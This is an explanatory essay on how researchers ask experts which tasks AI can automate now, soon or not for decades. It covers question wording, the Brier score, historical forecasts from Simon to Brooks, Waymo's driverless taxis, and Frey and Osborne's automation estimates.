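# Asking experts what AI can automate now, soon, or not for decades

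## What experts are asked, and how their answers are checked

To find out how much human work artificial intelligence (AI) can take over, researchers often ask experts in the technology. In one form or another, they ask each expert to place a task or ability in one of three groups: AI can do it now; AI will be able to do it soon, at least in some settings; or AI will not be able to do it for the next 5 to 20 years, or ever. No standard survey uses exactly this wording. Some researchers ask for a yes or no about today's machines, some for a year, and some for a probability. Such a procedure is called an elicitation, a term that covers the wording of the question, the answers on offer and how the researchers combine the replies. The period an answer refers to is its horizon.

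Labour economists ask experts about automation to learn which workers a new technology is likely to affect, and governments want the answers to plan help for people who have to change jobs. Education ministries need forecasts for later years, because a child who starts school in 2026 will not look for work until the late 2030s. The research group Epoch AI argues in its review of the field that the prospect of automating valuable tasks draws money into AI development, so a good estimate of when tasks will become automatable would also help forecasters predict how fast AI advances. Employers sometimes see experts' ratings too. In the experiment behind *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), employers guessed how far machines could take over the work of tax clerks, tax assistants, tax advisers and auditors. The researchers then showed groups of them ratings from Germany's Institute for Employment Research,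 let them revise their guesses, and asked what they expected for hiring and wages.

### One letter, three answers

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes to the family doctor to explain the diagnosis, treatment, test results and next steps. The facts for this discharge letter are often spread across several people's notes, and writing it takes time. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, can read the notes and draft the letter. Suppose a researcher asks an expert whether AI can do this task.

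Experts who say AI can automate a task now can easily defend that answer when the task is writing hospital discharge letters. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) compared 292 letters that doctors at a Dutch hospital had finished in one week of April 2025 with versions that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from the patients' notes. Clinicians who did not know which version was which gave both sets the same median total, 14 points out of 15, but found the model's letters a little less complete and more concise. Researchers at Imperial College London got a stronger result with a smaller model. Their study covered 1,294 hospital stays, half with an AI letter and half with the clinician's own. Twelve doctors approved 92% of the AI letters with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' letters.

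The same studies also support "soon, in some settings". In the Dutch hospital, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' letters for routine use, but only 85.3% of the model's. Twenty of the model's letters scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of those left out parts of the clinical course. The reviewers didn't have the full patient record, so they could have missed false statements that read plausibly. At Imperial, the AI letters sometimes contained incorrect information. In everyday use at the Dutch hospital, clinicians now have to review and edit every draft. Chelsea and Westminster, a hospital trust in London, has used a similar tool since August 2025. Digital Health News reported in *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) that the Royal College of GPs wants an independent safety evaluation, with tests in high-pressure environments, before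 other hospitals adopt it.

An expert can also answer "not for decades" in good faith if she pictures every hospital sending out letters that no doctor has read. That would require usable electronic notes, very few dangerous omissions in both rare and common cases, and someone willing to take responsibility for mistakes. The Dutch trial is far from showing this. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients that week, and only 300 had a finished doctor's letter for comparison.

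### What the question leaves open

A job is made up of many tasks, such as writing a letter. Economists usually take their lists of tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and the skills they need. Version 30.2 contains 18,797 task statements, according to *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026). The entry for *Hospitalists*, doctors who look after inpatients, lists 14 core tasks. One is to write discharge summaries and send them to the patient's own doctor, which has an importance score of 93 out of 100. Diagnosing and treating patients scores 98, and supervising nurses and training medical students are lower on the list. If an expert thinks AI can draft the summary, it doesn't follow that she thinks it can do the doctor's whole job, or even this whole task, since someone must still decide whether the draft is fit to send. Epoch AI likewise notes that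 technology has dramatically changed the tasks of secretaries and software engineers without fully automating either occupation.

"Do" is just as vague, since it can mean that the machine performs the task alone or that it helps a worker finish faster. Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings Lee and colleagues reuse, asked whether a language model with suitable software could cut the time for a task by at least half. A draft that a doctor corrects in a few minutes could meet that standard but would fail one that rules out human help. Epoch AI complains that much of the literature doesn't carefully distinguish full from partial automation, which makes the ratings hard to turn into definite predictions.

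Technical feasibility is different from adoption. A task is technically feasible for AI if somebody could build a system that does it, while adoption means that people or organisations use such a system. Lee and colleagues divide the range between the two into four layers, each roughly inside the one before: what AI could do, what the available tools offer, what workers use, and what workers hand over to an automated routine. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measures something close to the later layers. Its measure, "observed exposure", counts the tasks that language models could in theory speed up and that show automated use at work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that, in its European data, 1.5% of workers in the least susceptible fifth of occupations used generative AI at work, compared with nearly a quarter in the most susceptible fifth. Use therefore rises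 with feasibility, but most people in the occupations where AI should help most were not using it.

Most published ratings concern feasibility. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues criticise them for leaving out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. This criticism is fair when people read the ratings as predictions of job losses, but it is weaker against the ratings themselves, because an expert on language models may know a good deal about what the models can write and very little about hospital procurement. Epoch AI's worry, which is probably more serious here, is that a prediction that ignores deployment can be hard to prove wrong, because the strongest sign that a task can be automated is that somebody has automated it.

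How good must the work be? Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, have measured how much turns on this. They gave 41 language models realistic examples of more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and people with experience of the work scored the results from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager could use the output without edits and that it just met the minimum, 8 that it matched an average worker, and 9 that it was better. The models reached at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 in 49.7%, and 9 in 27%. These are the same outputs throughout; only the bar moves. (The percentages do not apply to work in general, since the researchers had first screened out tasks for which a language model seemed unlikely to save at least a tenth of the time.)

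A capability can also exist in one place and not another. Driverless cars, for example, carry passengers in only some cities. For the letter, the setting could be a teaching hospital with complete electronic notes or a small clinic with handwritten ones. An expert also has to assume some amount of development effort, because "today's AI" might mean a model as it comes, or whatever a capable team could build around that model in two years with a large budget. The Dutch hospital's tool took more work than pasting notes into a chatbot. Its records supplier built the tool into the records system and refined the instructions to the model over many rounds, with feedback from clinicians. Epoch AI, following earlier work by Arntz and colleagues, considers it important to distinguish tasks that need heavy investment before a machine can do them from tasks that need almost none.

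An engineer who builds such tools and a doctor who advises hospitals on patient safety could both read the Dutch and Imperial studies, dispute nothing in them, and still answer the question differently. The engineer might assume it is about a draft, in a hospital with good records, with a tool that a supplier has already built, and answer "now". The doctor might assume it is about letters that go out unchecked from any hospital in the country, and answer "not for 5 to 20 years". A researcher tabulating the replies would record a sharp disagreement about AI, even though the two only interpreted the question differently.

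It is hard to say how much of the disagreement in real surveys comes from how questions are worded. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) had 52 AI experts rate how far current systems could automate various work tasks. Their agreement was 0.539 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, even though the researchers had arranged additional reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together. Agreement between studies is worse. Epoch AI compared several published rankings of occupations and found that, even for the two most similar AI-specific rankings, one explained only 8% of the variation in the other. Those two studies differ in method as well as in what they mean by automation, so wording cannot explain all of the disagreement between them.

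### Three meanings of "never"

The answer "not for 5 to 20 years" is ambiguous even about dates. Someone who expects a capability in twelve years would agree with "not for 5 years" but disagree with "not for 20 years". Once the answer also includes "or never", people with quite different beliefs can choose it.

An expert may mean only that AI will not do the task within the period. She may know how people will build the system but think that building, testing and approving it will take longer than that. Her claim is about timing, so it can be checked when the period ends.

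An expert who ticks "not for 20 years" may mean that there is no known method for automating the task. For example, hospital doctors train and supervise junior colleagues, and she might be unable to name any method that would, with more money and time, lead to a machine that does this well. This is little help in predicting a date, because researchers may find a method next year or not for a century. Her answer combines what she knows about current methods with a guess about how soon someone will find a new one.

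The strongest meaning is that no machine could do the task, even in principle. Sometimes this is true by definition. If the task is for a doctor to take personal responsibility for the letter, no machine can do it, however good its letters are, because a machine is not a doctor. Without such a definition, the claim is very hard to support, because however long machines have failed, a later one could succeed and refute it. If a survey offers a single box for all of these beliefs, researchers cannot tell which one a respondent held.

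### From an answer to a score

A nowcast is a judgement about what existing technology can already do, and a forecast is a judgement about a later date. Researchers can check a nowcast immediately by running a test, but it goes out of date. Mertens and colleagues estimate that in the second quarter of 2024 the leading models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and that by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded on more than 70%. Both figures count work as successful if it earns at least the lowest passing grade. They also forecast that, if the recent trend continues, the leading models will succeed on 88% to 97% of such text-based tasks by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario, and nobody can check it yet.

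To score a forecast, someone has to decide whether the event happened. This decision is called the resolution, and people need to agree on its criteria beforehand. "AI will write discharge letters by 2030" is too vague. "By the end of 2030, in a blind trial at five or more hospitals, reviewers will trust AI letters at least as often as doctors' letters" is much better because it settles most of what the first version leaves open. It measures feasibility, whereas counting the hospitals that send out AI letters unchecked would measure adoption, and the two criteria could easily give opposite results.

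The forecaster must also give a probability, because "soon" cannot be scored. Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% should happen. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, so an expert who gives 70% to one event that does not happen may still be perfectly calibrated.

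The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each forecast, take the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the average over all $N$ forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. If an event happens, an expert who gave it an 80% chance scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$, while one who gave it 20% scores $(0.2 - 1)^2 = 0.64$, sixteen times as much. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a convenient baseline.

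Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to say what they really think. Suppose an expert gives 80% to each of ten events and eight of them happen. Her average score is $(8 \times 0.04 + 2 \times 0.64)/10 = 0.16$. If she had claimed certainty about all ten, the two that didn't happen would each have added a full point to her total, and her average would have been worse, at 0.20. It would also have been 0.20 if she had hedged at 60%.

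Good calibration alone does not earn a good Brier score. If half the events on a list happen, an expert who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but has not indicated which ones are more likely. The Brier score also rewards distinguishing events that will happen from those that will not, but it takes enough resolved questions to tell skill from luck.

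## Individual experts' predictions, from chess programs to driverless cars

In 1957 Herbert Simon made four predictions about computers that he expected to come true within ten years. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had recently helped to write a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. In a talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, he told operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan work such as factory schedules, that there were already machines that think, learn and create. Conversable Economist reprints the predictions in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

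| Simon's wording in 1957 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | Thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Decades late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s. |
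| A computer will compose music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | Arguable. Simon didn't say which critics, or how many. |
| "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about such programs | Wrong on a plain reading, though "statements about" programs leaves room for dispute. |

Simon gave no probabilities. If we treat him as certain of all four predictions, and generously count the music as a success, his Brier score is 0.75, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

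Simon was satisfied with his predictions. In a 1994 interview, he said that all of them had come true except the one about chess, which he had missed by only a factor of four, according to Langlois (2002), *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. When a computer scientist emailed him to ask for the source of the chess forecast, Simon replied that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He has a good case if the question is whether computers would ever do these things. But he had predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty, which is most of a working life.

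Part of the trouble was vague wording. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman complained in 1958 that Simon had applied words like "think" to machines "without a careful statement as to what is meant". The predictions also left "important" and "considerable" undefined.

The evidence behind these predictions was also thin, and Simon admitted that examples were "still very few". One program could tell the letter A from a round figure, one designed small electric motors, and one played a decent game of checkers. Simon was extrapolating from how quickly these programs had appeared. Many of his colleagues also believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, so progress in chess would carry over to everything else, but when Deep Blue finally won, it could only play chess.

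### "Any work that a man can do"

In his other famous forecast, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the forecast to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasting for the funder Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. By 1980, machines were still far from being able to do all the work people could.

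Simon was more careful in the surrounding pages than the quotation suggests. He was writing about technical feasibility, and he said separately that economics would decide how people used the machines. If computers became a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, a firm would employ fewer bookkeepers per thousand staff and more stenographers, even though computers were faster at both jobs. This is the principle of comparative advantage, by which people move to the work where the machine's lead is smallest. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

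He also predicted that machines would reproduce the brain's capacity for solving problems and handling information before they replaced the body. He wrote that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade", but that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". His dates were badly wrong, but the order has held up much better. Language models now do many text-based office tasks to a passable standard, while no robot can reliably help an old person out of bed.

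Other pioneers missed by similar margins. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", meaning it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and by 1970 he predicted about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

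In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky making an even bolder prediction, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The quote needs caution because Minsky denied saying it and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser concludes that the early optimism was real but that later writers have often exaggerated it, so anyone scoring these forecasts should check the original text first.

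### What Dreyfus said computers could not do

The best-known sceptic of the period was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He set out his case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and expanded it in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus argued that people think differently. A good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, and a listener uses the situation to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, without working through a list of possibilities. If he was right, adding more rules would not give a machine human intelligence, and early successes on simple problems were weak evidence that AI would solve harder ones.

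Dreyfus was mostly right about the research of his own day. In 1966 an official American committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and saw no immediate prospect of one, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had recognized how hard their problem was. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He concedes that he cannot know what he would have thought of it in 1965, before he knew how the next fifty years would go.

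Dreyfus is harder to defend when he generalises. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser takes this as loose shorthand for a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s, and points out that Dreyfus makes this clear elsewhere in the report. Read as a claim about those methods, it has held up well. Langlois reads him as saying that no computer will ever be able to do what brains do. Language models have refuted a large part of that broader claim, since they run on digital computers and routinely handle ambiguous sentences.

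Chess caused similar confusion. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could yet play even amateur chess. This was a nowcast, a claim about what programs could do at the time. When an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967, his critics were delighted, but the defeat showed only that his claim had gone out of date.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer than either Simon or Dreyfus to describing what eventually worked. At a panel discussion in 1961, he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which each function is spread over many components and no single component has a simple job. This fairly describes a modern neural network. Shannon thought it might require a new type of computer, but programmers later simulated such networks on ordinary ones. He gave no date, but in 1963 he rightly doubted that simulated nerve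 nets would produce spectacular results within a decade or two without a breakthrough in brain science.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Famous forecasts are a poor sample because people remember the ones that went badly wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five famous forecasts closely, including Dreyfus's criticism, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). Armstrong and Sotala had earlier used a broader sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), starting from 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

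To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if the forecaster gave one. If the only date was for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used it unchanged, reasoning that the list held about as many weaker predictions as stronger ones. He also had to judge whether phrases like "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

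The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. The data did not support the popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of its expected end. There was more support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The two groups' predictions looked almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

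That conclusion, which people still repeat, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It has a column for whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning that the forecaster relied on an expert's intuition (their own or somebody else's) instead of a model or an argument. Exactly 62 predictions carry that label. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted a researcher could count as an expert. Some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

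Armstrong then re-sorted the forecasters by occupation, and this time the groups differed. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8% of those from AGI researchers. These figures don't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

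The 95 predictions also don't represent expert opinion in general. Muehlhauser looked at 65 individual forecasts from a related collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the 65 were made between 1971 and 1992. Most researchers never published a predicted date, and those who expected slow progress may have seen less reason to.

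The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had much the same time spans as the rest, which Armstrong and Sotala thought ominous. This similarity is weak evidence that newer predictions share the old faults, because a prediction could be in the failed group only if its date had passed by 2012. A prediction made in 1995 for 2050, for example, could not have failed by then, however foolish it was.

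Armstrong and Sotala's argument for expecting poor forecasts doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, and it is the better part of the paper. Research on expertise finds that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Human-level AI is a unique event, and someone forecasting it may wait decades to find out if they were right. How well people forecast also depends on what is holding progress back. They can estimate the time needed for "grind", a known kind of work that takes money and effort, but they are bad at predicting when someone will have an "insight". Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians hardly tried to guess the date of.

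### A left turn across traffic

Predictions about driving test experts better than predictions about human-level AI, since many of the predicted dates have passed and anyone can see what the cars do. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a driver turning left across oncoming traffic to illustrate what is hard for computers. The driver has to take in cars, lights, signs and pedestrians and judge which of them are dangerous. Levy and Murnane thought computers could take over work that people can reduce to rules, and found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for this turn.

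This view was reasonable at the time. Two years earlier, Langlois had listed truck driving among the jobs that suit human abilities. He also expected driving to be costly to automate because roads were built for human drivers. It is usually cheaper to simplify a machine's surroundings, as railway companies did by laying tracks, than to build a machine that can handle anything.

In October 2010 Google announced that its prototypes had driven 140,000 miles, with trained people at the wheel to take over if necessary. Levy and Murnane had been right that no one could write down all the rules for driving, but they wrongly assumed that someone had to. Engineers combined detailed maps and laser sensors with software that learned from examples to recognise what was on the road. In 2013 Frey and Osborne took the cars as evidence that machines were moving into work nobody could reduce to rules. Truck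 driving later became a standard item in the AI Impacts surveys.

Car and technology companies then made the opposite mistake. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reproduces a 2017 chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars, mostly by senior executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as much as seven years earlier. By Brooks's count, none had come true, even late.

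Some executives kept missing much shorter deadlines. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive said the company's taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he said it would double, which would have meant about 60 cars. The cars carrying paying customers still had a Tesla employee on board.

Brooks's strict count depends on what the companies had promised. In 2017 a self-driving car meant one that would take its owner anywhere with no human help. On the industry's automation scale, a Level 4 car drives itself within a limited area and in suitable weather, and a Level 5 car drives itself everywhere. Nobody claims to have reached Level 5. Self-driving cars have so far arrived as a taxi service in certain cities, with staff on call to help the cars.

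### What "possible in some settings" means for a taxi

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless-car service in the United States. In November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026). At that volume, the cars routinely turn left across traffic. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. A machine can plainly drive a taxi around San Francisco on an ordinary day.

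In January 2026 Brooks described Waymo as driving on certain freeway stretches around San Francisco, for customers who had signed up. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks notes that Waymo pulled back from freeways on 19 May after several safety incidents. It later returned, but on 11 November California barred its driverless cars from freeways because several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day" (Carscoops, November 2026).

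Freeways are simpler in some ways, with no left turns across traffic and no pedestrians, but the cars go much faster. The trouble in November came from an unusual closure, which a car can drive for a long time without meeting. The range of settings can evidently shrink as well as grow. An expert who said in January 2026 that the cars could drive on freeways would have had to change that answer in May and again in November.

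Unusual events also cause trouble for driverless cars on city streets. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The software can treat these as four-way stops, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions.

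Remote staff can tell a driverless car which way to go when it gets stuck, and gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. Waymo does not publish how often its cars need help. Brooks mentions a belief that it happens every few miles, but this is hearsay. The frequency matters a good deal for the economics, because removing the driver was meant to save the driver's pay.

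An expert who says that AI can drive "in some settings" has to specify which cities, kinds of road, and weather they mean, how much human help the AI gets, and what happens when the traffic lights fail.

### Brooks's ledger

Brooks is unusual in having published a dated list of his own predictions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues complain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report for RAND that language models largely drafted, that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check people's calibration against. Brooks began his list on 1 January 2018, with sections on self-driving cars, on robotics and AI, and on human spaceflight, and has promised to review it every year until 2050. He has worked in AI since 1976 and has founded several robot companies. One of them now sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he isn't a neutral judge of the humanoid robots he criticises.

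Each item has one or more of three labels. "BY" a year means it will have happened by then. "NET" (no earlier than) a year means it will not happen before that year. "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050. He leaves the original wording unchanged and adds comments and colours to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. The table gives some of the AI items with his verdicts up to mid-2026.

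| Prediction of 1 January 2018 | Label | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Accurate: language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | NET 2032 | Waymo seems to offer this, but people still help the cars |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Accurate, called early |
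| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Lab NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration; deployment date called accurate early |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Accurate, called early |
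| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open; progress very slow |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". He found this ironic, since many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. His luckiest prediction was that the next big thing would come from work already published. The key paper behind language models had appeared in 2017, but he acknowledged that he had no idea language models would be the next big thing.

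His record is good, partly because of how he labelled his predictions. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something happens early, so it holds even if the thing never happens. Of the 18 items about cars, 14 are purely "no earlier than" and three are "not in my lifetime". Only one sets a deadline. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now says this prediction is "in grave danger". Someone who predicted that nothing would ever change would have done well on the other 17. It still took some nerve to publish them in 2018, when executives were promising the opposite. But they don't show that he can tell when something will happen, and nobody can compute his calibration because he gave no probabilities.

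He also grades his own predictions. The disputed case is a taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, which he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he predicted. He won't count it as a miss, because the companies had promised cars that needed no people, and he invented a grade called "hemming and hawing" for such cases. He has a point about the promises. But he didn't mention remote helpers in his 2018 prediction, and a passenger who now orders one of half a million weekly rides would probably say that the service had arrived, so an independent judge might well count the prediction as a miss.

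He may have judged his prediction about the conversational agent too harshly. He objected that language models remember only the text they are given and need added memory. But OpenAI had already enabled ChatGPT to save facts about a user in 2024 and to draw on past conversations in 2025. Whether that amounts to "long term context" depends on how much the agent has to remember, which he doesn't specify in his entry.

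Several of Brooks's predictions about cars went wrong for a reason Langlois would recognise. Brooks expected cities and road builders to adapt to driverless cars, with freeway lanes reserved for them from 2021 at the earliest and closely spaced convoys from 2024. None of that has happened. Waymo instead put its cars among human drivers on ordinary streets, so the cars had to adapt to the roads.

In mid-2026 Brooks graded seven more predictions before their dates, which left 19 open. His prediction about fifty cities seems likely to hold. Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand from ten to fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong. His January account of Waymo's freeway service is now out of date, but this doesn't weaken his predictions.

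Brooks's newer forecasts put him at odds with the companies building humanoid robots. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", while the head of one humanoid company has said that humanoid robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030. The executive's forecast is about adoption, and robots could sell that well while still being clumsy. Settling the disagreement about dexterity will require testing what the robots can pick up.

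## Frey and Osborne's labelling of seventy occupations

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, wanted to estimate how susceptible almost every job in the United States was to automation. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), they had experts judge 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on the answers and used it to rate 702. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. By August 2019 more than 4,100 works had cited the study, according to *Behind the headline number*, a long critique by Coelli and Borland (2019).

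### One question about a whole job

The experts were machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford University's engineering department. For each occupation, they looked over O*NET's job description and list of tasks, then answered the question, "Can the tasks of this job be sufficiently specified ..." They were therefore judging what existing machines could do if somebody had collected all the data the machines would need.

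An occupation got a 1 if the group thought machines could do all of its tasks, allowing for some simplification of the work, and a 0 otherwise. Frey and Osborne included only the occupations the group felt most confident about. Of the 70, 37 got a 1, including taxi drivers, cashiers, dishwashers, paralegals, and accountants and auditors. The 33 that got a 0 included surgeons, nurses, lawyers, clergy, waiters and economists.

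This is a much stricter standard than halving the time a task takes, which makes some of the 1s surprising. Coelli and Borland single out accountants and auditors, whose work, according to O*NET, includes interpreting records to give advice and interviewing staff. They also object to the condition about big data, because finding information is a large part of many skilled jobs and the experts had to assume that part was already done. Frey and Osborne do not explain how they combined the group's opinions, so readers cannot tell whether the accountants' 1 was unanimous or the result of a close vote.

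### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

To extend the labels to other occupations, Frey and Osborne needed a numerical description of each job. They believed there were three obstacles to automation, and chose nine O*NET measures to represent them.

| Obstacle | What machines lacked in 2013 | O*NET measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Reliable handling of irregular objects in cluttered places | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
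| Creative intelligence | A clear enough statement of what people value in new ideas | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Real-time recognition of emotion, and the common sense to respond | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

For most of these, O*NET rates the level of ability a job requires. Screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly a medium level, and open-heart surgery a high one.

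The model turns the nine numbers for an occupation into a single score, $f$, and then turns the score into a probability:

$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. In the simplest version, each measure has a fixed weight and the score $f$ is the weighted sum. Frey and Osborne got better results from a Gaussian process, which does not fix the formula in advance. It assumes that occupations with similar numbers should have similar scores, and it can represent cases where one measure matters only when another is high.

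To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Its AUC averaged 0.894. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen one labelled 0, so guessing would score 0.5. The simple weighted version scored 0.827.

This is a good result, but it measures agreement with the workshop's labels. If the experts were wrong about accountants, a model that reproduced their mistake would score higher for it.

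The model's estimates sometimes contradicted the hand labels. Waiters were labelled 0, not automatable, but the model gave them a 0.94 probability of automation. Surveyors were labelled 1, automatable, but the model gave them only 0.38. Frey and Osborne regard such differences as likely corrections of human error. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) say the model "was proven right" about waiters when a restaurant chain called Eatsa opened without any. This is weak evidence, because a restaurant without waiters shows that some customers will do without table service, not that a machine can wait tables.

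Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was at least 0.7. Those occupations accounted for 47% of American jobs. Another 19% of jobs were in occupations with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% were in occupations below 0.3. Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share with other cut-offs and got 64% at 0.5 and 31% at 0.9.

### Where "a decade or two" came in

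The workshop's question was about state-of-the-art equipment, so the labels are judgments about what could be automated at the time. The model's probabilities are estimates of whether an occupation would be labelled automatable, and they contain no dates either. Yet Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They added that readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the highest-probability jobs automated first.

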